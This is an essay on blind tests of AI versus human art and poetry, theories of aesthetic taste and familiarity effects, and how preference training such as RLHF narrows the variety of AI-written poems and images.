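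Hume also relied on the test of time. He argued that fashion or authority can make a bad poet popular for a while, but that Homer had pleased readers for two thousand years in very different societies. Such lasting appeal is a good reason to take canonical work seriously, provided that people don't admire it just because it is already famous.

The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu doubted that educated taste was a neutral standard. In *Distinction* (1979), based largely on surveys from the 1960s, he argues that people's tastes follow their class and schooling and help set them apart from other classes. When he asked which subjects would make a beautiful photograph, people with little education tended to favour things like a sunset, while more educated people were more likely to see beauty in things like cabbages.

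Bourdieu thought that upbringing and schooling taught educated people to attend to form, and that they really enjoyed what they had learned to value. Such people would prefer the same kinds of work in a blind test, so blind agreement among experts can't refute him.

It can't refute Hume either. The trained readers in the prose study may have agreed because they noticed the same things in the passages, because their courses had taught them to value the same things, or both. A wine course, for example, teaches people both to detect tannin and when to value it.

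Researchers could learn more by comparing experts from traditions that have had little contact. For example, painters trained in several countries could judge the same unlabelled pictures. If they agreed more with one another than with general viewers in their own countries, common schooling would be a less convincing explanation for their agreement. The test would be imperfect because art schools around the world share some ideas.

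### Richards's unsigned poems

In a well-known blind test at Cambridge in the 1920s, described in *Practical Criticism* (Richards, 1929), Richards gave thirteen poems to some four hundred students without telling them who wrote the poems or when. He handed out four at a time, hinted only that they were a mixed lot, and collected written comments a week later. According to the University of Cambridge's *Introduction to Practical Criticism*, he wanted students to concentrate on the words instead of received opinions.

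Davis quotes George Orwell's 1944 summary of the results. Many students praised a poem by Alfred Noyes that Orwell considered "completely spurious bombast", and one compared it to Keats. A sentimental ballad by a clergyman known as Woodbine Willie also did well. A sonnet by John Donne did not do well, and one student felt only disgust. Another called a poem by Gerard Manley Hopkins the worst they had ever read, although Richards had printed a faulty version of it. D. H. Lawrence's "Piano" drew many sneers and some praise.

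These students had a week with the poems, unlike people rushing through a paid online task, so hurry alone is less likely to explain why people reject difficult poems. Still, some students may have spent only a few minutes reading. Orwell's summary gives the most startling comments but no counts, so it doesn't show how common such reactions were.

Donne's reputation was very high at the time, and Orwell thought most of the students would have revered a poem with his name on it. If so, some of their usual respect for Donne came from his name. But the students were not the critics who had made his reputation, and Richards did not give the same unsigned poems to established critics. Both he and Orwell knew who had written each poem when they judged the students' answers.

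A commenter on Read's 2026 essay argues that removing the names destroyed the conditions for real judgment. Hume would probably have agreed in part, because he thought critics should judge a work from the point of view of its intended audience, which they can't do without knowing when and where it was made. A blind test can remove prejudice about a famous name but may also remove information a fair critic needs. Researchers could supply the date and hide the name, but in a comparison with AI the date would reveal which works were AI-generated.

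### Prestige or bad taste?

In his Astral Codex Ten post about his art test, Scott Alexander suggests that people admire whatever is sophisticated and prestigious and dismiss whatever seems new, low-status or easy, and that neither reaction has much to do with the picture. He allows that some people may really have an excellent eye for small faults.

His test is weak evidence for this conclusion. Most of his viewers were not professional artists, so their mistakes don't show that experts would make the same ones. Guessing who made a picture is also a different task from judging how good it is. To test the effect of prestige, researchers would have to show people the same picture with and without a famous name.

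Porter and Machery's label experiment comes closest. The labels there affected the ratings, but less than the poems themselves did.

The prose study is also hard to reconcile with Alexander's suggestion. Its trained readers clearly preferred the human passages to those of the prompted models, even though no famous names were attached. They were responding to something in the text, though prestige could still have shaped their training, as Bourdieu would expect.

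Alexander also cites a 2004 survey in which art professionals chose Marcel Duchamp's urinal as the most influential artwork of the twentieth century. They were presumably judging how Duchamp changed other people's idea of art. No one could see that by looking at an unlabelled urinal, so a blind test is a poor way to judge work whose value depends on its history. Reber and colleagues also point out that a work can have aesthetic value without being beautiful, and that a picture can please the eye without having artistic merit.

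In *People prefer A.I. art because people prefer bad art*, Read accepts that people probably do prefer AI art, but he blames their taste. He calls AI pictures kitsch, meaning comforting, accessible and flattering art, and thinks the winning café picture belongs in a dentist's office. He finds ChatGPT's poetry even worse. He says the highest-rated poem in Porter and Machery's study was a Whitman imitation that rhymes rustling trees with buzzing bees.

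Read says he found it easy to pick out the work of esteemed artists among Alexander's pictures and seldom suspected that a good picture was AI-made. But he had already seen much of the answer key, so his account is not blind evidence that he could tell good art from bad.

His argument also risks being circular, because he writes that people prefer kitsch to art "by definition". If kitsch just means whatever most people prefer, their preference for it can't show that they have bad taste. He needs a way to identify bad art that doesn't depend on who likes it.

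In his 2026 essay, Read adds that people may come to prefer clumsier writing as they learn to associate smooth prose with AI. The fluency account suggests that smooth writing would keep much of its appeal, at least when readers aren't thinking about AI. Repeating the same blind test every few years, with some readers unaware that AI was involved, would help show which is right.

### Looking again at Monet, Millais and Kinkade

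If people still like a work after looking at it many times, that might be a sign of quality that doesn't depend on critics, though familiarity itself can make people like things more. Cutting, a psychologist at Cornell University, argued in 2003 that this effect helps keep famous paintings famous.

He assembled 66 pairs of Impressionist pictures, each pair by the same painter and similar in style and subject. He counted how often each picture appeared in Cornell's library books and found 4,232 appearances in 980 books. When 166 students chose the picture they liked better in each pair, they picked the one reproduced more often 59% of the time. They recognised fewer than 3% of the pictures, so they were not just choosing ones they remembered. Students who had taken an art history course preferred the more often reproduced picture at the same 59% rate as those who hadn't.

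Publishers might reproduce better pictures more often. To test this, Cutting showed a later class 51 of the pairs during a term of lectures. Students saw the less published picture of each pair four times and the more published one once, for about two seconds each time and without comment. At the end of the term, 116 students chose the more published picture only 48% of the time, compared with 57% for the same pairs in the earlier class. The share fell in 41 of the 51 pairs, so the result did not depend on a few unusual pictures.

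A few seconds of extra viewing therefore moved the average preference by about nine percentage points, although the pictures themselves had not changed. This is good evidence that familiarity affects liking. It also weakens Hume's test of time, since a painting may stay popular partly because books keep reproducing it.

Cutting goes further and thinks exposure alone, not quality, explains his results. His experiment can't establish that, because familiarity could add to the effect of quality. He also matched the pictures closely, which probably left only small differences in quality for students to notice.

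He found that children aged six to nine did not prefer the more often published pictures, choosing them 51.2% of the time, and attributed this to their lack of exposure to art. But his statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 42% to 61%, which includes the adults' 59%. Even if the children really had no preference, that would also fit Hume's view, since children have had little practice looking at paintings.

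Cutting's data also count against the idea that people like typical examples best. Twenty-one students rated how typical each picture was of Impressionism, and these ratings hardly predicted which picture in a pair people preferred. But the comparison is narrow, because almost any Impressionist painting looks typical beside an abstract one.

Meskin, Phelan and colleagues (2013) asked in *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* whether familiarity also makes people like bad paintings more. They used landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais as good art and the work of Thomas Kinkade, a popular American painter, as bad art. According to the University of Leeds' *Does increased exposure to a piece of art make us like it*, people liked the Millais paintings more and the Kinkades less as they saw them more. Matthew Kieran, one of the researchers, concludes that quality matters as well as familiarity.

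If exposure always increased liking, viewers should have come to like Kinkade's paintings more too. The result is a real problem for the view that exposure alone makes a canon. But one painter can't represent all bad art. Viewers may have tired of Kinkade's pictures because they are simple or resemble one another, rather than because they are bad, though critics might say that these faults are related.

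The choice of Kinkade also raises a doubt. On Oxford University Press's blog, Meskin, Moore and colleagues (2013), the same team, explain that they had considered another supposedly bad painter, Eloyan, but dropped his paintings from the experiment after they began to like them. They reasoned that they should have come to like bad paintings less. This assumes part of what the experiment was meant to test. If researchers leave out bad-looking art that they come to like, participants are more likely to like the remaining art less with repeated viewing. The participants' reactions to Kinkade were still their own, but a fairer test would have included Eloyan too.

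Nobody has tried anything similar in the blind tests of AI work. A teacher could show a class the same ChatGPT and human poems every week for a term, without comment, and ask the students to rate them at the start and end. If ChatGPT's lead shrank as the poems became familiar, Read would have some evidence for his view that doesn't depend on his own taste. If the lead held, the first ratings would be harder to dismiss as a product of quick reading.

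### When preferring the easy poem is a mistake

A person who enjoys a ChatGPT poem more than one by Whitman can hardly be wrong about their own enjoyment, but they could be wrong to claim that the ChatGPT poem is better. Porter and Machery asked readers "How good is this poem?", which sounds like a question about quality, but some readers probably answered with how much they had liked it.

This is how Davis can think Whitman's poem is better without faulting readers who prefer the AI one. Similarly, many people think *War and Peace* is a greater book than the detective novel they take to the beach, but the detective novel is a good choice if they want an easy afternoon.

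Careful reasoning can even lead people to choose things they enjoy less. In a 1993 study by Wilson and colleagues, which Reber and colleagues describe, people who had to explain their preferences before choosing a poster to take home enjoyed their posters less than those who chose by instinct. Reber and colleagues warn that experts may make the same mistake when they buy art. This is a guess, and a practised critic may be better at giving reasons than someone suddenly asked to justify liking a poster.

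The easy poem would be a worse choice for a reader who, given time to get to know both poems, would come to prefer the other. In that case, an expert's advice would be useful even to someone who cares only about enjoyment, because it would predict the reader's later taste better than a first impression does. Researchers could test this by asking experts to rank unsigned poems, then seeing whether general readers' rankings move towards the experts' over several weeks of rereading. The readers would have to do this without seeing the experts' rankings, or they might just learn which poems they were supposed to admire.

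## What happens when models are trained on general approval

In preference training, developers adjust a generative AI model to produce more of what human raters chose in comparisons. In theory, this can turn a mild majority preference for plain poems into a model that writes almost no other kind. Finished models produce less varied work than the versions they started from, but much of the variety disappears before preference training begins. No blind test has shown that preference training created the plain style that general readers liked.

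### From raters' choices to a changed model

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to predict text, and first train it on good example answers, a step called supervised fine-tuning.

The fine-tuned model then writes pairs of answers to the same request, and raters choose the one they prefer. Developers fit a reward model to these choices. It gives each output a number, *r*, so that

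P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(*r*(A) − *r*(B))))

Two outputs with equal rewards should each win half the time. If one output's reward is 1 point higher, it should win about 73% of the time. Only the gap matters, so adding 10 to every reward would not change these win rates.

Finally, developers adjust the generator to make this quantity as large as possible:

average reward − β × distance from the starting model

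The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the generator's probabilities for different outputs have moved from their starting values. A setting called β controls how heavily training penalizes that distance. Without the penalty, training could push the generator towards strange outputs that the reward model overrates. A popular alternative, direct preference optimization (DPO), trains the generator on the chosen and rejected outputs without a separate reward model.

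Developers of image generators use similar methods, with preference datasets and reward models such as Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward and Human Preference Score. *Pick-a-Pic* (2023) collected choices from users of its own web application, who typed requests and compared the resulting pictures. The dataset contained over 500,000 examples, and *FestDPO* (2026) lists 851,293 pairs in a later version. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (2026) describes 25,205 choices collected for Human Preference Score from the Stable Foundation community on Discord, a chat platform. A larger Human Preference Score collection has about 798,000 choices.

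Most of these raters probably enjoyed making AI pictures, so they may not share the taste of general viewers or art experts. They also saw the request used to make each picture, so they could have chosen a picture for matching the request better rather than for being more beautiful.

### How a 70% majority becomes 4,800 to 1

Suppose 70% of raters choose a plain poem over a difficult one. Such a split is realistic, since Xiao and colleagues cite two earlier projects with disagreement rates of 23% and 37%, even among trained raters. To predict a 70% win rate, the reward model must give the plain poem a reward that is higher by ln(0.7 / 0.3), or about 0.85.

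If training reaches its ideal end point, the new odds of the plain poem are

new odds = starting odds × exp(reward gap / β)

If the model was equally likely to write either poem before training, and β is 0.1, one of the settings that Xiao and colleagues tested, the trained model would write the plain poem about 4,800 times as often as the difficult one (exp(0.847 / 0.1) = (7/3)¹⁰).

The table shows how often the model would write the plain poem for other majorities and penalties, again with equal starting odds.

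| Raters who chose the plain poem | β = 1 | β = 0.5 | β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 54% | 54% | 58% | 83% |
| 60% | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 70% | 70% | 84% | 99.98% |

Even a 54% preference, the figure reported for AI writing in the *New York Times* quiz, would become 83% at the weakest penalty. A β of 1 keeps the raters' split only when the starting odds are equal, and Xiao and colleagues stress that they never are in real models. If the model already wrote the plain poem nine times as often as the other, a 70% majority would raise the odds to 21 to 1, or about 95%, even with a β of 1 and a perfect reward model. Xiao and colleagues use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which the minority's choice disappears almost completely.

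Actual training may stop well before this end point. A model can also write countless poems, not just two. If a thousand plain poems had equal rewards, training would not change their proportions relative to one another. The calculation therefore explains how a model could come to write mostly plain poems, but not why those poems would be so similar.

The sharpening also depends on the request. For example, raters who judge poems in Whitman's style might reward free verse if they know his work.

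#### Strong and weak preferences count the same

Each choice counts once, however strongly the rater feels. If enjoyment could be measured in points, 70 out of 100 raters might enjoy the plain poem 1 point more, while the other 30 enjoyed the difficult poem 4 points more. The difficult poem would add more enjoyment overall (120 points against 70), but the reward model would learn only that the plain one won 70 to 30.

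Raters who dislike both poems usually have to pick one, as Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) note in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* Pick-a-Pic allowed ties, but a tie doesn't show whether the person liked both pictures or neither. According to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), raters under time pressure may also rely on superficial features, which would make their choices even more like the first impressions in the poetry ratings.

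### Do raters reward typical text?

The plain poems may also resemble one another because raters prefer typical text. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) call this preference typicality bias in *Verbalized Sampling*. They model the reward for a text as its usefulness plus α times the logarithm of the probability a base model gives it. If α is above zero, raters favour the more typical of two equally useful texts.

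A test of this used HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored answers for correctness and overall helpfulness. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same request with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

This is good evidence that raters favour typical answers, but they may have a good reason to. Of two equally correct answers, the typical one may be clearer or better organised. HelpSteer also isn't a poetry dataset, so the size of the bias could be different for poems.

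If raters have such a bias, preference training amplifies it. Among poems of equal real quality, training that reached its ideal end point would raise each poem's starting probability to the power 1 + α/β. If α equals β, the power is 2, so a poem that was twice as likely as another before training would be four times as likely afterwards. A smaller β would widen the gap. Across many poems, this would favour the few most typical ones, such as those with stock openings and familiar rhymes.

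We can't put the measured 0.57 directly into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues estimated it from probabilities per token (a word or part of a word), while the formula uses the probability of the whole text. The theory gives the direction of the effect on poems, but finding its size requires comparing real models.

### The same models at different stages

Some developers release the versions of a model from each stage of training, so researchers can see at which stage variety disappears. Zhang and colleagues tested the versions of Tulu 3, a family of models trained from Meta's Llama 3.1. They gave each version the beginnings of poems from the website PoemHunter and compared its continuations. Their variety score runs from 0%, when all the continuations have the same meaning, to 100%.

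The base model scored 45.4% for variety. The score fell to 20.8% after supervised fine-tuning and to 10.8% after preference training. Supervised fine-tuning removed 24.6 points, and preference training removed another 10, roughly half of what was left.

In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) tested two versions of Olmo 3, another openly released model, on fifteen kinds of task. Both versions had the same types of training but on different data. The "Think" version learned from the worked reasoning of two other AI models, while "Instruct" learned from a broader range of examples.

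| Model | Task | Loss at supervised fine-tuning | Further loss at preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 | Continuing poems | 54% | 22% |
| Olmo 3 Think | Average of 15 tasks | 62% | 4% |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | Average of 15 tasks | 38% | 23% |

The losses are percentages of the base model's variety. The two studies measured similarity with different programs, so the rows are only roughly comparable. In all three rows, the larger loss came before preference training. Some of the preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct came from an OpenAI model's judgments, so its 23% loss isn't purely an effect of human approval.

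Studies disagree about which stage of training reduces variety. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites a study by Liu in which supervised fine-tuning preserved variety and preference training reduced it. In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026), supervised fine-tuning could increase or decrease variety, depending on the model and the data. A developer's choice of examples may therefore matter as much as the training method.

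Losing variety isn't always bad, because some of a base model's variety can come from incoherence. In the Olmo 3 story-writing test, variety fell by 63%, yet an OpenAI model used as a judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. The finished Think model also used a wider range of words and phrases than the base model, but its stories were more alike in meaning. Matthews and Hamilton found a similar combination in poetry, with large vocabularies but the same few rhymes repeated.

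#### More predictable stories

Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, measured predictability instead of variety. They had successive versions of two small models, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, write very short stories. They then scored each story with a base model from the other family, measuring how surprising each word or word part was.

After supervised fine-tuning, which trains models to imitate examples, surprise as measured by an outside model was 9.2% lower for OLMo-2's stories than for its base model's, and 24.9% lower for Zephyr's. After preference training, the reductions were 7.0% and 24.0%, so that stage did not make the stories more predictable. This doesn't fit the typicality theory, which predicts that preference training should make writing more typical. The theory may still be right about larger models or other preference data, and the stories did become more predictable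 after preference training when surprise was measured with each model's own fully trained version.

AI models increasingly judge other models' writing, so a taste for predictable stories could reinforce this predictability. Nik Khah and Bahreini found little sign that training strengthened that taste in the models they tested. But when asked which of two texts was "more creative", one version of Zephyr chose a story's words in scrambled order over the story itself 87% of the time. Every version favored the story when asked which text was "better".

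#### Poems about coffee

In *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*, West and Potts (2025) asked people recruited through Prolific to compare four-line poems by the base version of Llama 3.1 and two versions given further training, Meta's own and Tulu 3. For each of four topics, people compared pairs from a set of fifteen poems, five by each version. They judged originality, pleasantness and overall preference in separate comparisons, with 60 for each topic and question.

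One of the base model's coffee poems describes caffeine kicking around inside the speaker's synapses. A Tulu poem calls coffee "a soothing friend" and rhymes "air" with "care".

On each of the four topics, the base model wrote the poem judged most original. The three versions each wrote a third of the poems, so if they were equally original, this would happen about 1% of the time. The two finished versions wrote the poem judged most pleasant on every topic, but that is much weaker evidence, because they wrote two thirds of the poems and would do this by chance about 20% of the time.

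Readers' preferences followed pleasantness (a rank correlation of 0.34) but not originality (−0.08). The base model's poems had a median preference rank of 10.5 out of 15, where 8 would be average, although one was the favourite on its topic. So these readers could recognise originality without liking it much. Porter and Machery similarly found that ChatGPT's poems were rated higher for overall quality but not for originality.

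West and Potts tested only twenty poems from each version. The finished models had gone through both supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and people were not asked about poems from between those two steps, so the test can't separate the effects of one from the other.

#### Overexposed pictures

Image generators can lose variety in a different way. *Taming Preference Mode Collapse via Directional Decoupling Alignment in Diffusion Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that models trained for high reward scores can settle on a single style or produce overexposed pictures. The paper attributes this to biases in the reward model, which the training exaggerates.

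Raters probably didn't want every picture overexposed. In the example of the two poems, the reward model captured the raters' preference accurately and training exaggerated it. Here, training exaggerates the reward model's mistakes, so the pictures may please hardly anyone. The researchers propose correcting the reward in the direction of its bias, and report more variety and better agreement with human preferences.

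### The missing link between training and the blind tests

The blind tests compared finished models with human poets and painters. Porter and Machery, for example, tested ChatGPT but not the same model before preference training. Their results show that general readers liked the finished model's style, but they don't show whether preference training produced it.

Readers usually preferred human poems to those by GPT-2, which had no preference training, while ChatGPT, which did have it, produced poems that readers preferred to human ones. Preference training may explain the difference, but ChatGPT was also a much larger and more capable model, and the two models were tested with different human poems and different readers.

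The plain style could have other sources. Base models are trained on a lot of old verse, most of which rhymes, and may produce more of the same when asked for a poem. Supervised fine-tuning could also add stock material directly. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* describes work by Hamilton and Mimno, who traced a recurring story pattern with the name Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in an open model's later training data. A model can pick up a habit like that through imitation, even if no rater ever preferred it.

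A better test would use a model whose developers have released a version from every training stage. Researchers could ask each version for poems on the same topics, then have poets and general readers judge them blind beside human poems. If rhyme, plainness and general readers' ratings all rose mainly after preference training, training on approval would be a convincing explanation. A rise after supervised fine-tuning would instead suggest that the examples used in that stage had more influence.

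Researchers could also test the raters' role directly by training two copies of the same model, one on general readers' choices between pairs of poems and one on poets' choices between the same pairs.

### Rewards based on experts' edits

Chakrabarty and colleagues trained reward models on 1,282 AI-written paragraphs, each paired with a version that a trained writer had edited. The models learned to prefer the edited version and to predict quality scores from 1 to 10. Because the two versions share most of their text, the differences point to particular faults, such as clichés or needless explanation. It is much harder to tell what a rater disliked when the choice is between two unrelated passages.

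The best reward model agreed with human judgments 74.3% of the time on a benchmark that combined five sets of comparisons. GPT-4o scored 40.9% when given no examples, partly because it tended to prefer AI writing to human writing. But some of the benchmark only required recognising AI text, so the AI detector Pangram, which was not trained to judge quality, scored 65.0% overall. The best reward model scored 67.3% on pairs written entirely by humans.

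A reward model based on trained writers' taste scored only 51.0%, about chance, on the one set that used votes from the general public. Different taste may be part of the reason, but the votes were also hard for other models to predict. Even OpenAI's o3 scored only 59.6%.

Chakrabarty and colleagues then used the reward model to select between drafts. GPT-4o and Llama wrote 100 first drafts, and versions of these models trained on the experts' edits produced twenty revisions of each. Nine professional writers ranked the first draft, a random revision and the revision with the highest reward. The average ranks, where 1 is best, were 2.26 for first drafts, 2.09 for random revisions and 1.58 for the highest-reward revisions.

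So the reward model picked revisions that these writers liked, at least in short passages of fiction, non-fiction and marketing. The test included no poems. It also used the reward model only to select finished text, so it doesn't show what would happen if developers trained a generator to maximise the reward. Such training could exaggerate the experts' habits, just as ordinary preference training exaggerates the majority's.

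The writers who ranked the drafts came from the mailing lists of leading American creative writing programmes, and students of such programmes had made the edits. The method therefore favours the taste of a fairly narrow group. The writers' agreement is useful to anyone who shares that taste, but it can't show that general readers would like the result more.

A later version of the reward model was also trained on scores that reflected prestige. To teach it about better human writing, Chakrabarty and colleagues added 100 paragraphs by five award-winning authors, each scored 10, and 80 paragraphs that writing students had published in respected magazines, each scored 7.5. They assigned these scores without blind judging. The new model then rated award-winning authors above AI models, partly because it had been trained on those scores.

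A reward model trained on expert edits can also go out of date. If models stop using today's clichés, writers will notice new ones that the old edits don't cover. Developers would need to keep paying writers to edit the latest output.

### Rewards for one person or one group

A single reward for everyone works poorly when people want different things. In the example of the two poems, a model trained with a separate reward for each reader would give 70% of them the plain poem and 30% the difficult one.

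*Personalize at Test Time* (2026) applies this idea to pictures by fitting a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most recorded choices. It set aside 50 of each user's choices to test whether the reward could predict them. Unlike these users, most people wouldn't compare dozens of pictures before asking for one they like.

A reward for a whole group, such as people who read poetry every week, would need fewer choices from each person. But someone would have to define the groups, and readers within a group can disagree. General readers of the prose passages agreed only slightly more than chance, so one reward for all of them would hide many different tastes.

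Personalized reward models can adapt to a change in taste if people keep making choices, but they may adapt slowly because they predict what someone will like from what that person has already chosen. A reader who picked rhymed poems for a year might come to love free verse after seeing more of it. A model that offers only rhymed poems would never show them free verse, so it would never collect the choices that could correct it.

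### Training for variety

Xiao and colleagues replace the training formula's penalty for moving away from the starting model with a bonus for spreading probability over many outputs. If 70% of raters prefer plain poems and 30% prefer difficult ones, an ideally trained model would write the two kinds in that ratio, whatever the starting model's odds of writing each.

Without restrictions, the bonus also encourages nonsense, because there are far more meaningless strings of words than meaningful ones. One small model trained this way wrote mostly unnatural text. The researchers therefore limited the bonus to outputs that were reasonably likely under the starting model. With this change, their measure of mismatch between a model's output and the reward model's preferences fell from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama 2 and from 1.16 to 0.68 for a smaller model.

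These tests used general conversations, not poetry. The limit could cause trouble for poetry because a poem's originality may be what makes it unlikely. Such a filter might treat T. R. Field's prayer in invented Slavic-sounding words as meaningless text.

If 70% of readers prefer plain poems and each reader asks for one poem, a model that always writes plain ones gives 70% of readers the kind they prefer. A model that matches the raters' split at random does so for only 58% (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3). Matching the split helps over many requests, because readers in the minority sometimes get what they like and everyone sees some of both kinds.

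Variety also makes it possible to notice when taste changes. If a model writes one difficult poem for every 4,800 plain ones, raters who compare its poems will almost never see a difficult one, so their choices couldn't show that they had come to prefer difficult poems.

Other researchers have proposed different formulas. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards uniform output, and that the usual penalty counters this pressure without removing it. It proposes dividing the reward by the output's probability, so that rare outputs count for more. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026) lists several methods that change the training examples or the reward, including one that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. Rewarding novelty alone would be a poor way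 to train a model to write poetry, because scrambled words are also novel.

#### Asking for several poems at once

Zhang and colleagues recover some variety without any additional training. Their method, Verbalized Sampling, asks a model for several answers and a probability for each. When they gave one model an ordinary prompt for stories beginning "Without a goodbye", three examples all opened with a woman named Elara vanishing from her side of the bed. With Verbalized Sampling, the stories were about a friend's email, the last star going out and a DJ collapsing in the middle of a song.

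On the poem test, the new method kept variety at around 30% after preference training, compared with 10.8% for an ordinary request. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), people rated pairs of poems 2.39 with the new method, 2.07 when the model wrote a list of poems, and 1.90 with ordinary requests.

The probabilities may not be necessary for every task. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the method did about as well as asking for many answers at once, and sometimes worse, though the tests used questions, not poems.

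Readers who are given several poems can choose the one they like, even as their taste changes. But they have to know to ask for more than one and be willing to read them all, and the model's default style stays the same for everyone else.
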